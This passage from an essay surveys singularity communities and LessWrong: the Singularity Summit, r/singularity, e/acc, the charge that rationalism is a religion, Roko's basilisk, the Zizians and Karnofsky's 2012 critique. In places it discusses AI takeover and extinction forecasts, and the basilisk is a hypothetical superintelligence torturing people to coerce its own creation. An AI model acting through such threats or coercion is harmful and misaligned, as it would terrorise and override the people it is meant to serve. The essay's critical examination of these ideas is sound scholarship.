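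The cosmists accept that minds may become very different from the human form, and they welcome this as growth. Goertzel wants to address the danger of AI by building it in the open and spreading control of it widely. He founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers can offer AI programs without going through a single large company. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned superintelligence to be just as deadly whoever owns it, so he sees spreading control as a solution to a secondary problem.

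### The Singularity Summit

Members of these groups used to speak at the same annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started it at Stanford University in 2006. Yudkowsky's institute ran it, and Kurzweil was one of the institute's directors for several years. More and Bostrom spoke at the first summit, as did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had argued against engineering better humans. Goertzel spoke at the next four. Hanson and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey spoke in 2009. Kurzweil was the only person to speak at all seven summits between 2006 and 2012.

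The 2010 Summit had the largest consequences. Two of its speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were looking for money to start an AI company, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel's firm invested in the company, which became DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014.

Hassabis and Legg would probably have found another investor eventually, and Legg was already worried about the risks of AI. Still, Yudkowsky, who especially feared a badly built superintelligence, had helped to start DeepMind, one of the companies most likely to build one. If the Summit had been a private workshop on AI safety, Thiel and Hassabis might not have met that way. Because it was a public event that brought together investors, inventors and people worried about AI, it spread the ambition to build superintelligence as effectively as it spread concern about the risks.

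The institute organised its last Summit in 2012, with speakers including Vinge and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. That December, Singularity University bought the event, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to concentrate on mathematical research and no longer needed a yearly event to attract supporters. Kurzweil's side kept the word "Singularity", which most people by then associated with his smooth curves.

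### Reddit's singularity forums

The largest of these communities today is r/singularity, a Reddit forum. It had over 955,000 members in 2023 and about 4 million in 2026, according to *About r/singularity* on The Hive Index, a directory that relies on figures from the communities themselves. Anyone can join with a click. Members mostly share news about AI, and a popular annual thread collects their predicted dates for human-level AI, superintelligence and the Singularity. They also often discuss longevity escape velocity.

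Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, studied 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from the six months after ChatGPT came out. They used ChatGPT to label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. The 6,797 comments from r/singularity, by 2,674 users, were more often positive than negative. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones on r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of Scott Alexander's old blog and the closest thing in the study to LessWrong.

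That fits the forums' reputations, but the study is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 665 comments came from r/slatestarcodex, written by just 275 people. Two researchers checked 200 of the labels and found them only moderately accurate. Negative comments could also reflect nearly opposite views, that AI is dangerous or that it is useless.

By 2026 r/singularity had lost much of its original character, and millions of people read it much as they would any technology news. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 98,261 posts from the forum and treated it as a general AI community, like r/ChatGPT, rather than as one that supports AI. They used a language model to find toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people away. Across the four general communities, 4.4% of posts were toxic, compared with 30.0% in communities devoted to supporting,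 opposing or arguing about AI.

Some enthusiasts wanted a return to the earlier optimism. The Latin Times describes r/accelerate as a pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity. Users of r/accelerate generally want AI to arrive as soon as possible and hope it will cure diseases and ageing.

The moderators of r/accelerate worry about how chatbots affect some users, but not about AI causing extinction. In 2025 they said they had banned more than 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who blamed chatbots for flattering unstable people. Around the same time, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting theories that newcomers had developed with chatbots, so both forums turned away some of the same kinds of posts despite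 disagreeing about almost everything else to do with AI.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by a user called Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The name of Verdon's hardware company, Extropic, recalls More's Extropian movement.

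*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) bases the movement's reasoning on physics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture useful energy and turn it into waste heat. Living things are good at this, and intelligence makes them better. Markets continue this process on a larger scale by moving resources towards the companies that use them best. It concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow, and that governments should not try to direct the process.

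One step in the argument uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose half of a population has two offspring each, the other half has four, and offspring take after their parents. The average is three. In the next generation, only a third have two offspring, so the average rises to about 3.33. If everyone had started with three offspring, the average would have stayed at three. The notes apply this to society and argue that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety.

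This is a reasonable argument for letting many companies try different products, since the bad companies go bankrupt and the good ones grow. It works only if each failure is limited to the company responsible. LessWrong's central fear is a failure that kills everyone, including the competitors who did better.

The argument also doesn't show that the winners would be good for people. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. Physics might predict that a process will happen, but that doesn't oblige anyone to help it.

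The notes accept that the winners may not be human. They say the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", in contrast to transhumanism. They also claim that the future won't belong to clever machines with no inner life, because conscious machines would outcompete them, but they give no evidence that consciousness helps anyone compete. The notes put much less emphasis on saving individual people from death than Kurzweil or Yudkowsky does. The goal they describe is to preserve intelligence in general and move it into machines so that it can spread beyond the solar system.

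Followers of effective accelerationism post online, found companies and oppose regulation. Mother Jones reports that they want money to go into technology companies instead of charity. Beff Jezos called charitable giving a waste because charities don't sustain themselves and grow as companies do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that innovation in a market is philanthropic in itself. He may well believe this, but he also has a financial interest in promoting the view, since his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies.

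*The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that the accelerationist movement is now mostly dead. According to the post, its followers included startup founders, investors and far-right provocateurs, who had little in common except a feeling of rebellion, and believing in AI no longer made them special once everyone agreed that it mattered. A commenter suggested instead that the movement faded because it had won, since all it really wanted was a technology industry free from regulation. Both explanations rest on impressions, as neither writer counted posts or followers. The commenter also mentioned a recent debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, so the movement still had some audience.

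Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, represented a milder version called d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and computer security, ahead of those that threaten them. That is much closer to what many LessWrong members want, and Buterin has given millions of dollars to MIRI.

### The groups side by side

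| Group | What it expects | How dangerous it thinks AI is | What it hopes for regarding death | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | Open-ended progress, with no fixed date | A risk to manage with optimism | Open-ended lifespans, with cryonics as a backup | Ran a magazine, conferences and a mailing list until the 2000s |
| Kurzweil and Singularity University | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Serious, but manageable as people merge with AI | Escape velocity around 2030 | Books, courses and conferences |
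| Humanity+ | Enhanced humans, with or without a Singularity | One of several serious risks | Much longer, healthier lives | Publishing and advocacy |
| Longecity | Treatments for ageing | A side issue | An end to involuntary death | Self-experiments and small research grants |
| Cosmists | Uploaded minds spreading through space | Less if many people control it | Uploading, and even resurrection | Build open AI systems |
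| r/singularity | Rapid progress, with many different dates | Opinions vary widely | Many hope AI will end ageing | Shares and discusses news |
| r/accelerate | A Singularity soon | Mostly less dangerous than delay | AI cures ageing | Promotes faster progress |
| Effective accelerationism | Intelligence spreading beyond biology | Less dangerous than regulation | Little interest in individual survival | Startups, investment and opposition to regulation |
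| LessWrong | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | Possibly fatal to everyone | Friendly AI or medicine, with cryonics as a backup | Research, forecasts and warnings |

### What sets LessWrong apart

LessWrong differs from other singularity communities most in what it expects to happen if AI development continues as it is. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence will be deadly unless its makers first solve a very hard problem, and much of the writing on LessWrong starts from that view. People there who expect AI to turn out well have to explain why, whereas on r/accelerate it is those who want to slow down who have to justify their position. Most LessWrong members are less gloomy than Yudkowsky, however, and the typical respondent to the 2024 census thought humanity would probably avoid a global catastrophe this century.

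Members also prefer to argue from causes rather than extrapolate from trends. Kurzweil extends past growth curves into the future, while Yudkowsky asks what caused the growth and whether those causes will still hold once AI does the work. This difference matters most when assessing danger, because trends in computing power may indicate when machines will match the brain, but not whether they will care about people. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are attempts to answer that second question.

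On timing, though, Kurzweil's method of extending trend lines has done well. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, when many experts considered that absurd, and several of the forum's leading forecasters now expect AI to replace human researchers even sooner. Those forecasters have also moved towards his method. *AI 2027* based part of its forecast on extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The forum's arguments about causes have been most useful for checking such extrapolations, as when titotal showed how much of that forecast came from one assumption about the shape of the curve.

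*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a text study posted on the forum, measured a similar move towards evidence. It covers 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers wrote 32 sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as tiny robots turning all matter on Earth into paperclips, and 32 about tangible ones, such as people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. A program then scored each post by how closely it resembled each set.

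Posts shifted towards tangible dangers after ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about both kinds of danger, so the shift didn't come from the forum splitting into two camps. The researchers checked the program's work against human judgments on only 40 posts. A post can also discuss a danger its author thinks unlikely, so the study shows what members were paying attention to rather than how worried they were.

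LessWrong members are also asked for probabilities unusually often. Followers of Kurzweil and users of r/singularity tend to give a date, while LessWrong members taking the census estimate how likely something is, and the organizers sometimes score their answers. This makes it easier to see who was wrong and by how much, though it hasn't made members especially good forecasters. People outside LessWrong also commit to specific predictions. In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who chatted with it would mistake it for a person.

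Finally, people around LessWrong responded to their fears by creating a research profession devoted to keeping AI under control, which none of the other groups did. They run the AI Alignment Forum, train newcomers and have colleagues in most of the leading laboratories. Goertzel and Verdon also do technical work, but they want to build more capable systems, and Longecity's members pay for experiments on ageing. It is harder to say how much the profession has reduced the danger, especially since some of its members helped to found the companies now racing to build superintelligence.

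### What the groups share

These groups quarrel, but they largely want the same future. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by a critic of both sides, observes that cautious *longtermists*, who give great weight to the distant future, also hope for a technological utopia. They want to slow down because they fear losing it. Accelerationists call such people "doomers" and "decels", which implies that they dislike technology. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who used to be an accelerationist himself. He wants to ban superintelligence, but he also wants people to live for as long as they like.

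These communities have also shared people and money. Hanson, More and Yudkowsky argued on the same mailing list. Bostrom co-founded Humanity+ and wrote the book that brought LessWrong's fears to a wide audience. Thiel supported Yudkowsky's institute, DeepMind and the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-ageing charity. He has since become a harsh critic of people who want to restrain AI.

Much of the disagreement between singularity communities also exists within LessWrong. Judging by the census, some members are about as hopeful as Kurzweil, while others think a global catastrophe is more likely than not. They disagree about whether the deaths of people alive today are a reason to build superintelligence sooner, as the dispute over Bostrom's paper showed. They also disagree about whether to work for AI companies. Some take jobs at Anthropic because they think careful people should be among those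 who build superintelligence, while others want governments to stop Anthropic from building it.

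## Are these beliefs a religion in technical dress?

Critics have compared LessWrong to a religion for most of its existence. Its best-known writers expect a superintelligence to end history as people know it, by either freeing humanity from death or destroying it. Some members have paid to have their brains preserved in the hope of being revived. The community also has a founder, a long set of founding texts and a yearly ceremony.

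### The ceremony

In December 2025 nearly five hundred people came to a music hall in Berkeley for Secular Solstice. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a live band, a 28-person choir, and chandeliers that went dark one by one as the songs moved from humanity's distant past to its uncertain future. At the darkest point Raymond Arnold, who founded the event, told the audience he didn't think "we're gonna make it". He put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% and thought this might be the last Solstice.

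Arnold held the first Secular Solstice in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York flat. He now helps to run LessWrong and has described his role as that of a "village priest". Duncan is a hostile writer, but the word "priest" is Arnold's own. Kleske reports that Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who studies secular communities, sees the shared houses, founding texts, conversion experiences and apocalyptic story as the marks of a cult.

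The *New York Observer* made a similar point in a 2012 portrait of the city's futurists, noting that outsiders found it harder to dismiss members as a "doomsday cult" because they called themselves rationalists. The most damaging part of the charge is that people who gave up religion have rebuilt it out of computers because they fear death and want their lives to matter. If so, they use probability theory only to justify a conclusion they wanted anyway.

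### What scholars have studied

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who felt trapped in a bad world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and hoped to live there in purified bodies. God brings the new world in the ancient texts, while in the modern ones technology brings it and people upload their minds. Geraci also spent time at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and talked to users of the virtual world Second Life.

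Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky. The readers of an ancient apocalypse were certain that their side would win, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that everyone will probably lose. He also wants governments to stop superintelligence from arriving, while believers don't usually try to keep their god away. The comparison fits him much better at seventeen, when he longed for the Singularity.

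The anthropologist Abou Farman's *On Not Dying* (2020), based on his fieldwork among American cryonicists and other people who hope to live indefinitely, traces their hopes to tensions in secular thought. Someone who thinks that a person is a working brain, and that nothing follows when it stops, has a strong reason to keep it from stopping, while someone who believes in a soul can accept death because it isn't the end. If Farman is right, these people want to live forever partly because they have no religion, which is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge that their beliefs are a religion.

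Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a harsher argument in a 2024 paper. They group seven movements under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movements' history through writings, leaders and funders, and conclude that all seven seek utopia through technology and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of this utopia drives the race to build general AI and draws attention away from people whom AI companies already harm.

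The movements are linked, since many of the same people argued on the same mailing lists. The inheritance from eugenics is harder to judge. Huxley's generation supported sterilisation, in some countries by force, while Yudkowsky and Soares propose that parents could choose to have more intelligent children. But a plan to breed cleverer people invites comparison with eugenics, and so does some of the movement's past, such as the racist email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023.

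This history doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres address that question separately, arguing that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything because nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work. They want companies to build AI for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky, for very different reasons, also thinks nobody should now be trying to build a machine that outdoes people at everything.

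### Roko's basilisk

The forum's most notorious idea appeared in a post on 23 July 2010 by a member called Roko. Its name comes from the mythical creature that kills people who look at it. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A benevolent superintelligence could save a great many lives, so it would want people to build it as early as possible.
2. It can't act on the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
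3. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, some of them will help out of fear.
4. It might therefore adopt that policy, and torture simulated copies of the people who failed to help.
5. Anyone who has read this far now knows about it and is under the threat.

The idea depends on Yudkowsky's theory of how to act when somebody can predict you. In a standard puzzle, a very accurate predictor offers you two boxes. One holds £1,000. The other holds £1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place when you choose, so taking both always gets you £1,000 more than taking just the second box. Yet people who take only that box leave with £1 million, while people who take both leave with £1,000. Yudkowsky's theory recommends taking one box, because your way of choosing affected what the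 predictor did earlier. Roko applied the same logic to threats. Members who think a copy of you is you would also have to care what happened to the copies.

Most members rejected the argument, and it has several flaws. Once the superintelligence exists, torturing anyone uses up resources and can't make it exist any sooner. The threat could work only if people today could predict the machine's behaviour in detail, the way the predictor in the puzzle predicts theirs, and they can't. If people consistently ignore such threats, the machine gains nothing by adopting the policy in step 4. Someone could equally well imagine an AI that punishes people for helping rather than for not helping.

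According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, Roko meant the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to suffer the same way. He didn't think the argument worked, but he worried that somebody might find a version that did.

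The ban drew more attention to the basilisk. Outsiders concluded that the forum's clever members must be terrified, and in 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The singer Grimes put it in a music video, and a joke about it later brought her together with Elon Musk. Gwern Branwen, who knew the forum well, wrote that only a few members took it very seriously. He was amused that people felt so sure of the victims' feelings without having met any of them.

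The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the posts and the discussion around them. She treats the basilisk as *implicit religion*, a secular commitment that takes a religious form, and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be so much worse than anything they give up by believing. The likeness is obvious, but most members dismissed the basilisk, so it is poor evidence of what they believe. The ban is better evidence of how the forum worked in 2010, when one man could decide that an idea was too dangerous to discuss and the subject then stayed closed for five years.

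### The Zizians

At least one person took the basilisk seriously. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a former reader and commenter on LessWrong, had written that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. This was almost the reverse of Roko's threat, in which the AI punished people for *not* helping.

A small group, which journalists call the Zizians, formed around her in the Bay Area. News reports have linked its members to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, a border agent in Vermont, the parents of one associate, and two people from the group. LaSota and three others had protested at a CFAR gathering in 2019. LessWrong and related meetups banned the group for what they described as aggressive behaviour.

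Nothing in the forum's founding texts recommends violence. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people who conclude they should do something terrible for the greater good should distrust their reasoning, because human minds are good at producing such excuses. A handful of people is also too small a group to show what thousands of readers believe.

Even so, the group took some of its preoccupations from the wider community. Anna Salamon of CFAR told the *Times* that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Someone who thinks that everything depends on the next few years can justify almost anything, and a forum that encourages people to follow arguments to odd conclusions will occasionally attract someone who follows one to a disastrous end. Leslie (2025) makes a similar point in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*,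 calling rationalism admirable in many ways but arguing that people who push it too hard end up in fantasy.

### The argument of autumn 2026

The charge reached a far larger audience after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI. His farewell post, which drew more than a hundred million views within a day, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above one in ten within ten years. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan yet.

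The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quotes the Defense Department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and reports the president's view that an AI takeover is a hoax. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, sees the campaign as a way to discredit a much wider worry about AI before it could turn into legislation. If that was the aim, the campaign hadn't succeeded by late September, when a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

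Other writers criticised the community's beliefs. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, called rationalists an "eschatological movement" awaiting a "Machine God", though he also thought Yudkowsky still ran LessWrong. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere but claimed that it long predated his work in the industry and that an organised network had helped him publicise it.

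Coxon's past does matter in one way, because someone who already feared AI when he took the job gives weaker evidence about what he saw there than someone who arrived unworried. Hubinger used to work at MIRI, so he and Coxon probably learned the argument from many of the same people, and their testimony is not fully independent. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, built their careers well away from the forum. Both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

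Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, does better than most at separating whether these philosophies are absurd from whether AI is dangerous. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published on the site, he calls the popular versions of the philosophies absurd and says it gives him pause that so many people who fear AI hold them. He adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine.

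In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) takes on the forecast, starting from the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

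### Truth and social life

The charge of religion mixes claims about the world with claims about how a group of people behave, and different evidence bears on each.

| Part of the charge | What it concerns | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon and kill everyone | Truth | Measurements of AI progress and tests of how AI systems behave |
| Preserved people may live again | Truth | Tests of whether preservation keeps the brain's wiring readable |
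| Members have founding texts and a yearly ceremony | Social life | Observation, and few people dispute it |
| The group can harm vulnerable people | Social life | Accounts from members and former members |
| Members trust their founder and ignore outsiders | Both | What happens when somebody criticises him |

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Religions have promised for thousands of years that the sick will be healed, and antibiotics now heal many of them. But the resemblance is a fair reason for suspicion. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so anyone who follows the forum's own advice about priors should start out doubtful and ask for unusually good evidence.

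Members also reply that their claims, unlike those of a religion, are about events that people can check. But some religious claims can be checked too. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't appear, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. The better test is how believers respond to evidence. On takeoff, leading forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier in response to published measurements, and *AI 2027* corrected errors that an outsider found. However, nobody could confirm the central claim, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to do so. On that point members have to rely on arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, so it is important that they listen to people who think the arguments are bad.

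### A critic the members applauded

The best evidence that LessWrong's members do listen to criticism is a post published on the forum in May 2012. Readers kept asking Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, whether they should donate to Yudkowsky's institute. In Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he told them not to.

Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's theory. The institute hoped to prove that an AI's goals were safe and then switch the AI on. He thought that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, there was more than a 90% chance of disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that reports its answer instead of an "agent" that acts on it. Google Maps, for example, works out the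 best route and shows it to you, but it doesn't drive the car. Finally, he thought there was more than a 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. Together, his figures leave less than a 1% chance that the theory would both matter and work.

He was just as blunt about the organisation, which he said had few impressive supporters and published little. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He thought its people seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little that would show it. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't prove the writer can play.

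Members loved Karnofsky's post, which was among the most upvoted on the site for years. One reader was "blown away" and wanted the institute to hire Karnofsky. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, another member called the post excellent and proposed a separate thread for each objection, so that none would get lost. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He said in the comments under Karnofsky's post that most of the institute's advisers were pleasantly surprised when he telephoned them, because nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't been able to run the organisation and had known it.

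Few churches would be likely to react like this. But the institute mainly conceded criticisms of its management, and admitting to bad bookkeeping is much easier for a believer than giving up a belief. Yudkowsky held firm on the theory, replying that a badly designed "tool" could go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent.

He may have been right to hold firm. A systems administrator in the same comments explained that whenever he wrote a program that reliably gave him good answers, he soon let it act without asking him, because that saved work. AI companies have since done the same, turning chatbots that answered questions into agents that write code and send emails. Karnofsky's argument about testing has held up better, since researchers have learned a great deal from experiments on weaker systems. He also became more worried. According to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, he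 later took leave from running Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety.

### The echo chamber complaint

Karnofsky was also an unusually easy critic to welcome, because he was polite, controlled access to donors, and agreed with members about the stakes. GiveWell (2010) had already published his view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. How members treat a critic with less standing is a harder test.

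One such person complained in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that some topics were taboo on the forum, including the karma system itself, and that members downvoted anyone who raised them. He had made factual mistakes, and asked whether readers would have judged them so harshly if they had liked his conclusion. We can't tell from the votes, because a downvote doesn't record its reason. Another reader, who came mostly for the psychology and had no clear view of the institute, said that before Karnofsky's post he had often heard on the forum that giving it money was a good idea. If his experience was typical, readers had for years heard mainly the case in the institute's favor.

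Karnofsky also worried that when outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its people tended to blame the outsiders' poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments. He thought they were too inclined to hire and listen to people who already agreed with them. Both habits are very tempting to people who believe they are more rational than others. One commenter who counted himself among the institute's people took the point seriously enough to ask whether someone who had kept a small business going for five years might be more rational than they were.

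The voting rules can make deference worse. The early karma minimum for posting could keep an unpopular critic from making his case. Today, votes from high-karma users count for more, which gives the most influence to people whose writing the community already likes. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so they can reward a critic they think is wrong.

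Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that when doubters leave a group, those who remain have fewer people to argue with, and their average opinion becomes more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. When one LessWrong member announced his departure in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a reply thanked him for his contrarian views and asked him to turn his objections into several long, well-researched posts. The request was friendly, but it meant a lot of work for someone who had just decided that the site wasn't worth his time.
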